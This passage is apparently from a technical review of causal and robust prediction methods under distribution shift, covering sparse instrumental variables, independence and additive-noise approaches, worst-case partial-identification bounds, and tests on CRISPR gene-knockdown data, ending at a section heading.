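Choosing between A and B requires an assumption that treats them differently. One candidate is sparsity, the assumption that few of the predictors affect Y. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, choose the coefficient vector with the fewest nonzero entries among those that solve the instrumental-variable equations.

In the two-variable example, the solutions are (1, a) for any a. Only (1, 0) has a single nonzero entry, so the rule returns model A. If A is true, the analyst has the causal predictor and is fully protected against shifts of X₂, even though X₂ never shifted in training. If B is true, the analyst uses X₁ alone and has an error of 401 at v = 10, compared with 3 for the causal predictor of B. A small departure from sparsity does less harm. If the true effect of X₂ is 0.1, the same shift adds only 1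 to the error.

Sparsity can also replace missing instruments when the environments move every variable. Suppose there are three predictors and two independent instruments. A unit of one instrument raises X₁ and X₂ by 1 each, and a unit of the other raises X₂ and X₃ by 1 each. If only X₂ affects Y, with coefficient 2, the equations are

β₁ + β₂ = 2 and β₂ + β₃ = 2

The solutions are (2 − t, t, 2 − t) for any t. Only the solution at t = 2, which is (0, 2, 0), has a single nonzero coefficient, and it is the correct answer.

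Pfister and Peters give three conditions under which the sparsest solution is the true one. The instruments must move the true causes in as many independent directions as there are causes. No smaller or different set of variables may reproduce the effect of the causes by an exact coincidence of coefficients. No other set of the same size may respond to the instruments in the same directions as the true causes.

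In the example, the coincidence occurs if X₁ and X₃ are the true causes, each with coefficient 2. The equations are then the same as before, so the rule wrongly returns (0, 2, 0). This requires two exactly equal effects, which almost never happens if the coefficients are drawn at random. The third condition fails more easily. If the true coefficients are (2, 0, 3), no solution has only one nonzero entry, and (2, 0, 3), (0, 2, 1) and (−1, 3, 0) tie for the fewest with two each.

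When the pattern of effects is favorable, the number of instruments can be as small as the number of causes, which is why one batch label was enough for model A. But *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects* (2026) shows that a guarantee of recovering every parameter with at most s nonzero entries, including the coincidental ones, requires at least 2s instruments. The difference between two such parameters can have 2s nonzero entries, and the instruments have to detect that difference. For two causes among ten predictors, this means at least four instruments instead of the usual ten.

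Pfister and Peters' spaceIV estimator tries all sets of one variable, then all sets of two, and so on. At each size, it applies the Anderson–Rubin test to the set that fits best and stops if that set passes. If no set passes up to a chosen maximum size, it returns the last estimate with a warning that the assumptions may be wrong.

The tests of spaceIV used 2,000 random linear models with 20 predictors, 10 instruments and two causes. All three conditions held in 1,867 models, and spaceIV did well on these at the largest sample size, 1,600. In 83 models, a different pair of variables solved the equations equally well, so spaceIV could choose the wrong pair even when it was told how many causes to look for. In the remaining 50, the instruments did not move the two causes independently, and the estimate was poor even when the method was given the true causes.

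The method is also risky when some predictors are effects of Y. Suppose X₃ equals Y plus noise, and the instruments affect X₃ only through Y. Then Y − X₃ is unrelated to the instruments, so X₃ alone passes the test even if Y has five causes. If a later shift affects only X₃, the prediction changes even though Y does not.

### Using more than the averages

Instrumental-variable equations use only covariances, so they capture only an instrument's effect on the average of X. If the instrument is independent of the noise in Y, however, the whole distribution of the true residual, including its variance, stays the same whatever the instrument's value, as in the version of invariant causal prediction for hidden confounding. *Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) uses this independence, a stronger requirement than zero covariance, to estimate the effect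 of X on Y.

A two-batch version of one of their examples shows the gain. Let the batch label Z be +1 or −1, and let

X = ZU + ε₁

Y = X + U + ε₂

where the hidden confounder U and the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal variables. X averages zero in both batches, so the covariance equation holds for every coefficient b. The variance of Y − bX is (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 in the batch with Z = 1 and b² + (1 − b)² + 1 in the other. These are equal only for b = 1, the true effect.

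To apply this to data, the researchers minimise a measure of dependence between the instrument and the residual, which is zero only when the two are independent. They re-analysed a study of 3,010 American men that used growing up near a four-year college as an instrument for years of education. The standard instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of a year of education on the logarithm of wages was 0.142 (95 percent interval 0.050 to 0.273). The independence method gave 0.160 (0.097 to 0.208). The least-squares estimate of 0.072 lies within the standard interval but below the independence method's interval.

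The extra precision requires that the instrument not affect the noise in Y at all. Suppose the laboratory measures Y less precisely in the batch with Z = 1, so that the variance of ε₂ is 2 there and 1 in the other batch. The two residual variances are then equal at b = 1.25, where the residual is exactly independent of the batch label, so the method returns 1.25. The covariance equation would still be correct, but it could not determine b in this case.

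Independence does not help with X₂ in the two-variable example, because the batches did not change even the variance of X₂. The prediction guarantee of Saengkyongam and colleagues is similarly limited. A predictor whose residual is independent of the instrument has the same error under every new distribution of the instrument that stays within its training support.

### One environment and additive noise

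Yang and colleagues use no instruments or environment labels. They assume Y = g₀(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the causal prediction g₀(X), so g₀ has the same average squared error at every predicted value. Other predictors often lack this property. For example, one that relies on an effect of Y may have larger errors at some predicted values than at others. The method adds a penalty for this unevenness to the squared error. As the penalty weight λ grows, the learned predictor approaches the most accurate one among those whose average squared error is the same at every predicted value.

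That predictor is g₀ if one more condition holds. Yang and colleagues call it orthogonality, and it requires that no predictor g with an even error be correlated with ε. The proof expands the squared error:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(g₀(X) − g(X))²] + 2E[(g₀(X) − g(X))ε] + Var(ε)

The middle term is zero, because g₀(X) is independent of ε and g(X) is uncorrelated with it. The error is therefore at least Var(ε), and it equals Var(ε) only if g and g₀ agree.

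Identifying the causal function g₀ gives protection in directions that never varied in training. In one simulation, X₁ causes Y with coefficient 2, X₂ is an effect of Y, and the noise distribution has two separate peaks instead of being normal. Least squares had a test error of 2.86 without a shift, 9.17 when the effect of Y on X₂ changed sign, and 13.86 when that effect also doubled. The new method had errors between 4.01 and 4.03 throughout, about the same as the causal predictor. In a harder simulation with a neural network and a curved g₀, the method recovered g₀ only in part. Under the strongest shift, its error was 2.30 at the best penalty weight, compared with 5.01 for plain training and about 1 for g₀. When the weight was too large, the fitted function was farther from g₀ than with plain training.

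The method fails when the data are jointly normal and the least-squares predictor differs from g₀. The least-squares residual is then independent of X, so its average size is the same at every value of X, and no other predictor has a lower error. The method therefore returns least squares instead of g₀ for every λ.

The two-variable example with normal noise shows what the assumption rules out. For the model with an effect a of X₂, the covariance between the causal prediction X₁ + aX₂ and the noise ξ − aη₂ is

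0.5 + 0.5a − a²

This is zero only for a = 1 and a = −0.5, so the additive-noise assumption excludes every other model, including A and B. Applied to a single batch, the method returns the least-squares rule for that batch, 1.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. An analyst could also take the coefficient of X₁ from the batches and use the assumption only for X₂. Of the two remaining models, a = 1 has the lower training error, 1 against 1.75, so the analyst would predict with X₁ + X₂. If A or B is true, that rule's error at v = 10 is 101. Sparsity and additive noise lead to different predictors from the same data.

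### Which assumptions the training data can refute

Since A and B produce the same training data, any test rejects B equally often whichever is true. A test that rejects B 5 percent of the time when B is true also rejects it only 5 percent of the time when A is true, so the data cannot confirm the choice of A over B.

Data can sometimes refute an assumption by ruling out every model it allows. Several of the assumptions above can be tested this way.

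| Assumption | When the training data can contradict it | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| f continues in a straight line outside the training range | Never | The whole assumption |
| f has no slope above K | When f is steeper than K inside the range | Slopes outside the range |
| At most s predictors affect Y | When there are more than s instruments and no set of s variables passes the Anderson–Rubin test | Whether the sparsest solution that passes is the true one |
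| The noise in Y is independent of the instrument | When every candidate predictor leaves a residual that depends on the instrument | Whether a predictor that passes is causal |
| Actions move the hidden variables linearly | When these variables are observed and respond along a curve to the training actions | Linearity for stronger actions |
| Environments only shift X (boosted control functions) | When X differs between environments in more than its mean | Whether future shifts keep to the training directions |
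| The noise is additive and independent of the causal prediction | When no candidate predictor has an even error | Whether a predictor with an even error is causal |
| Orthogonality | Never | The whole assumption |

Yang and colleagues provide a test for whether a predictor's error is even, but they state that orthogonality cannot be tested with a single distribution. A wrong predictor can also pass the test, as least squares does on normal data. The NILE procedure similarly tests whether its residual is related to the instrument, but this does not check f outside the range of the training data.

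Sparsity is the clearest example of an assumption that can be tested in general but not where the analyst needs it to choose the causes of Y. With ten instruments, an analyst can easily find that two variables are not enough to explain Y. But if the only instrument is a batch label that moves only X₁, the set {X₁} always solves the equation exactly, so the data can never contradict the claim that X₁ is the only cause. Data from another environment that moved X₂ could contradict it, but the analyst would then no longer need to assume sparsity.

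An analyst who doesn't want to rely on any of these choices can instead assume only that the size of β* is below some limit. This leaves both A and B possible and limits how bad the predictions can be in either case.

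## What an unseen direction costs: the partial-identification results of 2024 and 2025

A limit on the size of β* still allows every model below the limit, so its usefulness depends on how much those models differ. Kostin and colleagues calculated that difference for the linear model, with any number of predictors and environments. They first had to establish which models remain possible and when those models share a best predictor.

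### The models that remain

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of η, let c be the covariance of η with ξ, and let Mₑ be the matrix of second moments of the shift in environment e. The average product of X and Y is

Σβ* + c in an environment without a shift

(Σ + Mₑ)β* + c in environment e

Subtracting the first from the second leaves Mₑβ*. An analyst can compute both this difference and Mₑ, the difference between the second moments of X in the two environments, from the data. Each environment therefore determines β* along its own shifts, and together the environments determine β_S, the component of β* in S. They give no information about the rest of β*, because Mₑα = 0 for every vector α orthogonal to S.

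Every such α gives an equivalent model with causal parameter β* + α and noise ξ − αᵀη. Model B, for example, comes from model A with α = (0, 2).

### One best predictor or many

Suppose the second moments of the test shifts stay within a matrix M. Setting the derivative of the closed-form worst-case risk to zero gives the best linear predictor for a known model:

b = β* + (M + Σ)⁻¹c

Moving to the equivalent model with β* + α also changes c to c − Σα. The best predictor then changes by

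α − (M + Σ)⁻¹Σα = (M + Σ)⁻¹Mα

Kostin and colleagues split the bound into a seen and an unseen part:

M = γM_seen + γ′RRᵀ

M_seen contains only directions in S. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unseen directions in which test shifts may occur, and γ′ limits the squared size of those shifts. Unlike γ, which multiplies something observed, γ′ is in the squared units of X. Since M_seen α = 0, the best predictors of the two models differ by

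γ′(M + Σ)⁻¹RRᵀα

If the test shifts stay within S, there is no R and the difference is zero. Then, for every γ, all equivalent models have the same best predictor, so anchor regression needs no further assumption.

Otherwise the best predictors differ, and no compromise is nearly optimal for all of them. When a linear predictor b differs from a model's best predictor by a vector w, its worst-case risk under that model is wᵀ(M + Σ)w above the minimum. If the best predictors of two models differ by D, then for any b the excess is at least ¼DᵀMD + ¼DᵀΣD under one of the models. For models A and B this is

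γ′²/(1 + γ′)

which is 99 for shifts of X₂ by up to 10, 0.5 for shifts by up to 1, and 0.0001 for shifts by up to 0.1. Like the floor for a known shift, this excess has no ceiling unless something limits a.

Some test shifts lie partly inside S. If X₁ and X₂ move up together by 1 at test time, all four entries of M are 1. Then Mα = (2, 2) for α = (0, 2), so A and B have different best predictors, even though one of the variables moved in training. The split into M_seen and RRᵀ leaves out such mixed shifts, but an analyst can cover this example by allowing squared shifts of 2 in X₁ and in X₂ separately.

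### The price in error

Theorem 3.1 of the same paper adds the assumption that β* has length at most C. Every remaining model has a causal parameter of the form β_S + α, so the length of α is at most

C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²)

For a given model, the terms in c and Σ that contain α cancel, and the worst-case risk of a predictor b becomes

γ′‖Rᵀ(α − b)‖² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM_seen(β_S − b) + R₀(b)

where R₀(b) is the error in an environment without a shift. Only the first term depends on α. When X shifts in an unseen direction, the prediction changes according to b and the outcome according to α, and the mismatch multiplies the shift. The mismatch is largest when α has its full length and points in the opposite direction to the unseen part of b. The largest risk over all remaining models is therefore

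γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM_seen(β_S − b) + R₀(b)

Kostin and colleagues call this the worst-case robust risk. An analyst who has chosen C, γ, γ′ and R can compute it from the training distributions, even though the true model's risk remains unknown.

In the two-variable example, let C² = 5. The data fix the coefficient of X₁ at 1, which leaves C_ker = 2, so the effect a of X₂ can be anything from −2 to 2. (No batch is unshifted, but the two batches move X₁ by equal and opposite amounts, so their midpoint can serve as the reference.) The risk to minimise is

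γ′(2 + |b₂|)² + (1 + γ)(1 − b₁)² + (1 − b₁) + b₂² − b₂ + 1

The best b₁ is the one that anchor regression chooses. The best b₂ is

(1 − 4γ′)/(2 + 2γ′)

as long as this is positive, and zero from γ′ = 0.25 upward. The table shows the result at γ = 9, which allows X₁ to shift by up to 3.

| γ′ | Largest shift of X₂ | Best b₂ | Its worst-case robust risk | Anchor regression (1.05, 0.5) | Pooled least squares (1.25, 0.5) |
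|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 1.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.293 | 1.350 | 1.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.975 | 2.288 | 2.688 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.975 | 6.975 | 7.375 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 16.975 | 25.725 | 26.125 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 400.975 | 625.725 | 626.125 |

For the best predictor, raising γ increases the risk very little. Even if X₁ can shift without limit, the risk at γ′ = 1 rises only from 4.975 to 5. Raising γ′ always increases the risk more, and past the threshold each unit of γ′ adds C_ker², which is 4 here. Because γ′ is a squared distance, doubling an unseen shift quadruples this part of the risk.

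Using a nonlinear predictor does not remove this error. The models with a = 2 and a = −2 produce the same training data, but their outcomes differ by 4v when X₂ shifts by v. By the two-point inequality used for A and B, any predictor therefore has an error of at least 4v² under one of them. For the largest allowed shift, this lower bound equals C_ker²γ′. The error of the theorem's linear predictor is within about 1 of the bound in every row of the table.

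### When to ignore a direction

The best b₂ reaches exactly zero at a finite γ′ because the penalty for using X₂ has a kink at zero. Starting from b₂ = 0, a small coefficient on X₂ lowers the ordinary error at a rate of 1 per unit, because X₂ carries information about the hidden confounder. It also raises the penalty for unseen shifts at a rate of 2γ′C_ker, or 4γ′ per unit. Once 4γ′ exceeds 1, the penalty grows faster than the ordinary error falls.

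Kostin and colleagues prove that in general the best predictor has no component in the unseen test directions once γ′ is at least

(κ + 1)‖RRᵀc_S‖/C_ker

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, and c_S is the covariance between η and the noise in the model with α = 0. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example it gives a threshold of 0.5, twice the true one.

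A predictor can ignore a direction and still use every variable. Suppose, as in an earlier variant of the example, that the batches move X₁ by ±1 and X₂ by ±2 together while the true coefficients are (1, 0). The unseen direction is (−2, 1). When shifts in both the seen and unseen directions may be large, the best predictor approaches 0.2X₁ + 0.4X₂. If X₁ falls by 2 and X₂ rises by 1, the prediction does not change.

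Corollary 3.2 applies the same formula to anchor regression and pooled least squares. The risk of each rises with γ′ at the constant rate (C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)², where b is the method's coefficient vector. Neither method takes γ′ into account, so neither reduces its reliance on the unseen directions as γ′ grows. In the example, both have b₂ = 0.5 and a rate of 6.25, compared with 4 for the best predictor. The risk of anchor regression stays 0.4 below that of least squares, but this difference is more than a third of the least-squares risk at γ′ = 0 and less than 0.1% of it at γ′ = 100.

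For very small unseen shifts, anchor regression is close to optimal. At γ′ = 0.1 its risk is 1.350, and the minimum achievable is 1.293. It also remains optimal at any γ′ if its solution has no component in the unseen directions, as happens in the example when X₂ is not associated with Y. It falls short when strong confounding lies along an unseen direction, because that direction then carries a signal that is useful for prediction in the training data. An appendix extends the result to DRIG.

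### Estimating the predictor

To apply the theorem, an analyst estimates S from differences in means and covariances between environments, then estimates β_S by projecting the anchor regression solution for very large γ onto S. In the example, that solution is (1, 0.5) and its projection is (1, 0). The analyst then minimises the sum of the reference error, a penalty for departing from β_S in the seen directions, and a penalty for using the unseen ones. If nothing is known about future shifts, R can cover every direction at right angles to S.

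The first step is hard because, in a finite sample, the estimated means and covariances differ a little in every direction, so every direction appears to have shifted. Kostin and colleagues prove that their estimator approaches the right answer as the sample grows, but only if the estimate of S also approaches the true S. They suggest that this is possible when, for example, the analyst knows how many directions shifted.

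They tested the method on simulated data with 15 predictors. Six environments each had a random mean shift of length 1, and a seventh had none, so S had six dimensions and the other nine were unseen. The true β* had length 10. Its component in S was random, and they chose the rest to be as harmful as possible, pointing it against the association that least squares finds.

In the first test, the new environment shifted only in seen directions, with γ between 0 and 10. The errors of anchor regression and the new predictor stayed almost flat, while the error of least squares rose linearly with γ. The second test held γ at 40 and added shifts in two unseen directions, with γ′ between 0 and 2. All three errors rose linearly with γ′. The new predictor's error had the smallest slope and closely matched the theoretical minimum, while the errors of anchor regression and least squares rose much more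 steeply.

These results show that the estimator works at realistic sample sizes when the assumptions hold. They don't show how often the worst case occurs in practice, because the simulation deliberately used the worst model and gave the method the correct γ′. The paper's other experiment uses gene-knockout data instead of a chosen model.

### A causal diagram instead of a size limit

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) bounds the error in an unseen environment for variables with finitely many values. The analyst supplies a causal diagram showing which variables may influence which others and where hidden common causes may act. For each training environment, the analyst also lists the variables whose mechanisms may differ at test time. The mechanisms themselves remain unknown. A quantity such as a classifier's error is *partially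 transportable* if the training distributions and the diagram together imply an upper limit on it.

The smallest example has a binary input X, a binary outcome Y and a hidden common cause. The test environment has the same mechanism for Y as the first training environment and the same mechanism for X as the second. Every case belongs to one of eight types, because X is 0 or 1 and Y responds to X in one of four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. So a model of an environment is a list of eight probabilities, one for each type.

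The training models must reproduce the training data. Each of the four kinds of response must be as common at test time as in the first environment, and each value of X as common as in the second. These conditions leave open how responses and values of X combine in the test environment. The worst test error is the largest error these conditions allow, and it can be found by linear programming. The rule "predict the opposite of X" is wrong in about 10 percent of cases in one training environment and 6 percent in the other. Its worst test error is about 18 percent, and no other rule has a lower one.

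Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the limit obtained this way is exact for any diagram over finitely many discrete variables, meaning that some model that fits the data attains it. Because the number of types grows very quickly with the number of variables, they also represent the mechanisms with neural networks, which share parameters wherever two environments share a mechanism according to the diagram. They train the networks to fit the data while making a given classifier's error as large as possible. To find a good classifier, their algorithm generates data from the worst test environment found so far, retrains the classifier on the hardest of the generated datasets, and repeats until it can find no worse environment.

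In one simulation, Y depends on ten binary causes and a hidden factor. A variable W also depends on the hidden factor, and a variable Z copies Y in 90 percent of cases and W in the rest. The mechanisms for W and the ten causes can change, but the mechanism for Z cannot. A rule that uses the causes and W had errors of 1 and 4 percent in training, but a search over test environments found one where its error was about 90 percent. The causal rule, which uses only the ten causes, had an error of 20 percent everywhere. The algorithm's solution was to predict Y from Z alone, with a reported worst error of 5 percent. So the causal rule is not the safest choice when the analyst knows that the mechanism for an effect of Y, such as Z, will not change.

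The 5 percent figure is probably too low, because the simulation's equations allow a test environment in which W is always the opposite of Y and Z is wrong in 10 percent of cases. A search that stops before reaching the maximum gives a limit that is too low, which matters more in larger problems that nobody can check by hand.

The researchers also applied the method to Colored MNIST, using a diagram under which only the assignment of colors may change. They estimated worst-case errors of about 95 percent for plain training, 90 percent for group distributionally robust optimization and 65 percent for invariant risk minimization. Their own classifier learned to ignore color and reached about 25 percent, the lowest possible worst-case error. They note that the comparison is unequal because the other methods did not have the diagram.

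Kostin and colleagues describe their approach as the more agnostic of the two because it needs several environments but no prior knowledge of the causal structure. In the two-variable example, a causal diagram would help only if it ruled out an effect of X₂ on Y, which amounts to assuming sparsity. A diagram that includes this effect and a hidden common cause of X₂ and Y is consistent with both A and B. Jalaldoust and colleagues don't need a limit such as C because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Squared error on an unbounded outcome has no maximum, so bounding it requires some other assumption.

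### Guessing C

The training data cannot determine C. They rule out any value below the length of β_S, which is 1 in the example, but none above it. C also depends on units, since measuring X₂ in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100. For the gene data, Kostin and colleagues set C_ker to 1.

A wrong guess about C_ker often does little harm to the choice of predictor. In the example, the best b₂ depends on C_ker only through the product γ′C_ker, and b₂ is zero whenever that product is at least 0.5. For unseen shifts of up to 1, an analyst who believes that C_ker is 0.5 and one who believes that it is 50 both use 1.05X₁. But the first analyst's upper bound on the error is 1.225, while the second's is 2,500.975. So the theorem is more useful for choosing a predictor than for judging whether that predictor is good enough.

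Which quantity the analyst limits matters more than how tight the limit is. Limiting β* assumes that effects are small, but an analyst could just as reasonably assume that confounding is weak. In the example, the covariance of η₂ with the noise is 0.5 − a. Limiting its size to 0.5 keeps a between 0 and 1, a range centred on the least-squares coefficient of 0.5 instead of on zero. The best b₂ is then 0.5 for every γ′. At γ = 9 and γ′ = 1, the worst-case robust risk is 0.975 for anchor regression and 1.975 for a rule that ignores X₂. A looser limit on confounding widens the range of a but keeps its centre, so it raises the risk without changing the best predictor. The advice to ignore unseen directions therefore depends on limiting the effects. An analyst who limits confounding should use the least-squares coefficient, even with the same data and the same set of equivalent models.

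Neighbouring fields often place limits on confounding. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026), for example, trains a score against the worst case over a set of distributions that hidden confounding leaves possible, because the weights that would correct the data exactly cannot be known under confounding.

Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification*, list other ways to narrow the set, such as assuming that the causal function is monotone, smooth or sparse. They report that the resulting bounds often rule out almost nothing in practice, and they propose using known symmetries as well. If X₁ and X₂ were readings from two interchangeable sensors, swapping them could not change the effect, so *a* would have to equal the known coefficient of X₁, which is 1. If adding a constant to X₂ could not change the effect, *a* would have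 to be 0. An approximate symmetry restricts *a* to a range of values.

Akbar and colleagues also use symmetries to transform the data, changing the inputs in ways that should not affect the outcomes and keeping the outcomes the same. If the symmetry holds, the new data have the same distribution as data from an intervention on X. In the example, an analyst could add random numbers to X₂ and obtain data that appear to come from the missing environment. But the analyst would then estimate a = 0 whether A or B is true, so this step is reliable only if the symmetry holds. Akbar and colleagues therefore include a procedure that guards against a wrong symmetry.

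### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The model that determines the best b₂ in the example has a = −2, so X₂ lowers Y, and confounding must be strong enough to make the two positively associated in training. Its noise variance is 7, compared with 1 in model A. One could reasonably object that a predictor should not give up useful information to guard against such a strange model. The table gives the risk of three rules, all with b₁ = 1.05, under three values of the true effect at γ = 9 and γ′ = 1.

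| Coefficient of X₂ | Risk if a = −2 | Risk if a = 0 (model A) | Risk if a = 2 (model B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest worst case) | 4.975 | 0.975 | 4.975 |
| 0.25 | 5.850 | 0.850 | 3.850 |
| 0.5 (anchor regression) | 6.975 | 0.975 | 2.975 |

At this strength of shift, ignoring X₂ is better than anchor regression when a is negative and worse when a is positive. An analyst who is confident that a is positive should keep X₂ in the model.

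Less pessimistic criteria also reduce the coefficient. If all values of a from −2 to 2 are equally likely, the rule with the lowest average risk has b₂ = 0.5/(1 + γ′). The rule that minimises worst-case regret, measured against the best linear predictor for each model, has the same coefficient. This coefficient, shown in the middle row of the table, shrinks towards zero as γ′ grows. The three criteria differ in how quickly they reduce reliance on X₂ as the possible shift grows, but all eventually reduce it towards zero. Even averaging over models doesn't preserve the least-squares coefficient unless the average is centred on a positive effect.

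The analyst may also guess the magnitude of the shift too high or too low. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) examines shifts whose direction is known but whose magnitude is not. It compares worst-case optimization over a set of distributions with a method that sets a target for the loss. Neither method is always less sensitive to the shift, but worst-case optimization is less sensitive when the analyst has guessed the magnitude correctly or too high. That result comes from a different setting, where the sets of distributions are defined by distance from the training data, but it suggests that with a worst-case method, setting γ′ too high is safer than setting it too low.

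Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, observes that raising γ in anchor regression extends protection in every seen direction at once. In one of his examples, 90 percent of the training data come from environments that shift X₁ by ±1, and 10 percent from environments that shift X₂ by ±3. Anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, but it then also protects against shifts of X₁ by ±3, which never occurred, and loses accuracy in the common environments.

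Londschien's method changes the penalty by averaging the squared mean residual over only the worst fraction of environments, for example the worst tenth, instead of over all of them. With γ = 1, it covers the rare shifts of X₂ by ±3 but shifts of X₁ only up to ±1. He proves an exact worst-case guarantee for this smaller set of shifts, without requiring the noise to be equally strong in every environment. The method avoids some unnecessary protection, but every shift it covers is still a combination of training shifts. Like the method of Berarducci and colleagues, it has no parameter that an analyst can adjust to protect against a shift in a new direction.

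The worst-case calculation can also help researchers decide which data to collect next. Kostin and colleagues suggest finding the model under which a given predictor would do worst, then running the experiment that would most reduce the risk. In the two-variable example, that experiment moves X₂, which would reduce C_ker to zero and remove the γ′ term.

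## Tests on gene-knockout data

Researchers can measure how often shifts in unseen directions harm predictions in practice by training a model on some perturbations and testing it on others. This requires real data on variables perturbed one at a time, which genetics has on a large scale.

In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues published measurements from millions of human cells. They used CRISPR, a tool that can target a chosen gene, to silence the expressed genes one at a time, and recorded the activity of many genes in each cell. For part of these data, the method lowers a gene's activity without removing the gene, so "knockdown" is more precise than "knockout", although papers on prediction use both terms.

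Cells with no silenced gene form a reference environment, and each knockdown adds another environment. A predictor estimates the activity of one gene from the activity of others. Because the researchers know which gene they silenced in each cell, they can tell in advance whether a test set contains a knockdown that the training set lacked.

### One knockdown in training, others at test

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang used K562 cells, a line derived from a leukaemia patient. Their processed data had 162,751 cells and 622 genes, and they kept the 28 genes that were always active in unperturbed cells. They used each of the 28 in turn as the outcome Y. The predictors were the three genes most strongly correlated with Y, which they chose with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

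Each training set combined 10,691 unperturbed cells with 20 cells from the knockdown of one of the three predictors. There were three training sets per outcome, 84 in all. In the test sets, 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the cells came from knockdowns of the other two predictors. The rest were other cells from the knockdown used in training.

Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the test shift. At strength 0.1 they tested on only the tenth of each knockdown's cells in which the silenced gene's expression stayed closest to its normal average, and at 0.9 they tested on nine tenths of the cells. Nine strengths and four shares gave 3,024 test errors for each method.

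The tests compared five methods: least squares, invariant causal prediction with tests at the 5 percent level, anchor regression, DRIG (which also uses changes in variance), and a new worst-case robust predictor. Anchor regression, DRIG and the new predictor all used γ = 50.

When every test cell came from the knockdown in the training data, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. Once some test cells came from other knockdowns, both did worse than least squares, and the worst-case robust predictor did better than the existing methods. Its lead over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of cells from other knockdowns. As the shift became stronger, its error stayed fairly stable, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose markedly. The ranking therefore depended on which gene the researchers had silenced, as the theory predicts.

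### Why anchor regression fell behind least squares

In the two-variable example, anchor regression always had a lower risk than least squares, even under unseen shifts. On the real data, least squares had the lower risk. A likely reason is that the two predictors in the example are uncorrelated, whereas genes chosen for their correlation with the same outcome tend to be correlated with one another.

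Suppose η₁ and η₂ have a correlation of 0.8 and model A is otherwise unchanged, so X₂ has no effect on Y. Least squares on unperturbed cells gives 1.28X₁ + 0.28X₂, using both predictors as proxies for the hidden confounder. If the training knockdown moves X₁, anchor regression with large γ reduces the coefficient of X₁ to its causal value of 1. X₂ is then the only proxy for the confounder, and its coefficient rises to 0.5. The worst-case robust predictor for large shifts is X₁ alone.

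The table gives the errors when the knockdown of either gene moves that gene by 3 units.

| Rule | 0% of cells from the unseen knockdown | 33% | 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 1.28X₁ + 0.28X₂ | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Anchor regression, X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.26 | 3.00 |
| Worst-case robust, X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anchor regression performs best at 0 percent and worst from 33 percent onward, as in the K562 data. Protecting against the knockdown of one gene made the predictor rely more on the other.

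This order depends on X₂ having no effect. In the equivalent model where X₂ has an effect of 0.5, a shift of X₂ by 3 gives an error of 0.75 for anchor regression, 1.17 for least squares and 3.25 for X₁ alone. The success of the worst-case robust predictor suggests that, among these genes, associations with Y came more often from shared regulation or effects of Y on the predictors than from effects of the predictors on Y. The lasso selects genes by their correlation with Y, whatever its cause. This reading of the result is only plausible, because departures from the linear model could produce the same ranking.

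A regression on the knocked-down gene alone might have done as well. In the two-variable example, the worst-case robust predictor drops X₂ once γ′ reaches 0.5 with C_ker = 1. A weight of 50 is a hundred times larger, so the method probably ignored nearly everything in the directions it classed as unseen. If so, its predictions came mainly from the direction of the single training knockdown. The comparison did not include the single-gene regression, so it is unclear how much the rest of the method contributed.

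### How far the K562 result reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, but each point in the published comparison is an average over 28 outcomes and three training knockdowns. An average can hide a few outcomes for which an ignored gene has a strong effect and the worst-case robust predictor does badly. The comparison is useful for judging typical performance on these genes, but it does not test the bound.

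Using γ = 50 for every method probably gave them different amounts of protection against shifts. Kostin and colleagues describe weighting each environment by its share of the cells. With 20 cells out of 10,711, that share is 0.19 percent, and multiplying it by 50 gives about 9 percent. If the experiment used these weights, anchor regression protected only against mean shifts of up to about 0.31 times the size of the training knockdown. The worst-case robust predictor used the identity matrix instead, so γ = 50 allowed a shift of about 7 units in any direction. Choosing γ separately for each method might have changed the gaps between them.

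The measure of shift strength is also imperfect. Suppose a knockdown lowers X₁ by 2 in every cell and the noise is normal. A cell in which X₁ still equals its normal average of 0 has η₁ = 2. In model A, η₁ has a covariance of 0.5 with ξ, the noise in Y, so ξ averages 1 in such cells instead of 0. The low-strength test sets may therefore contain cells with unusual noise rather than a weak shift. Selecting these cells changes the noise distribution, which the theory assumes is fixed.

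Silencing a gene is not quite an additive shift either. Adding an independent quantity to a variable can't reduce its variance, but a gene whose activity is near zero can vary only a little. Complete silencing would also remove the hidden confounder's influence on that gene. Kostin and colleagues were surprised that a predictor derived for the linear model did so well on the knockout data.

Each problem had three predictors, so a single training knockdown left at most two unseen directions. With hundreds of predictors and a few knockdowns, there would be far more unseen directions than seen ones, and ignoring all the unseen ones could discard most of the useful information. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would hold in that setting.

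A new knockdown may also shift expression partly along a direction seen in training. Suppose gene 1 activates gene 2, and silencing gene 1 in the training data lowers X₁ by 1 and X₂ by 0.5, so the seen direction is (1, 0.5). A knockdown of gene 2 that lowers only X₂ by 1 has a component of 0.45 along that direction, which accounts for 20 percent of the shift's squared length. Test sets with "100 percent unseen" cells can therefore contain some shift that the training data cover. A knockdown with no such overlap might produce larger gaps between the methods.

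### New genes without new directions

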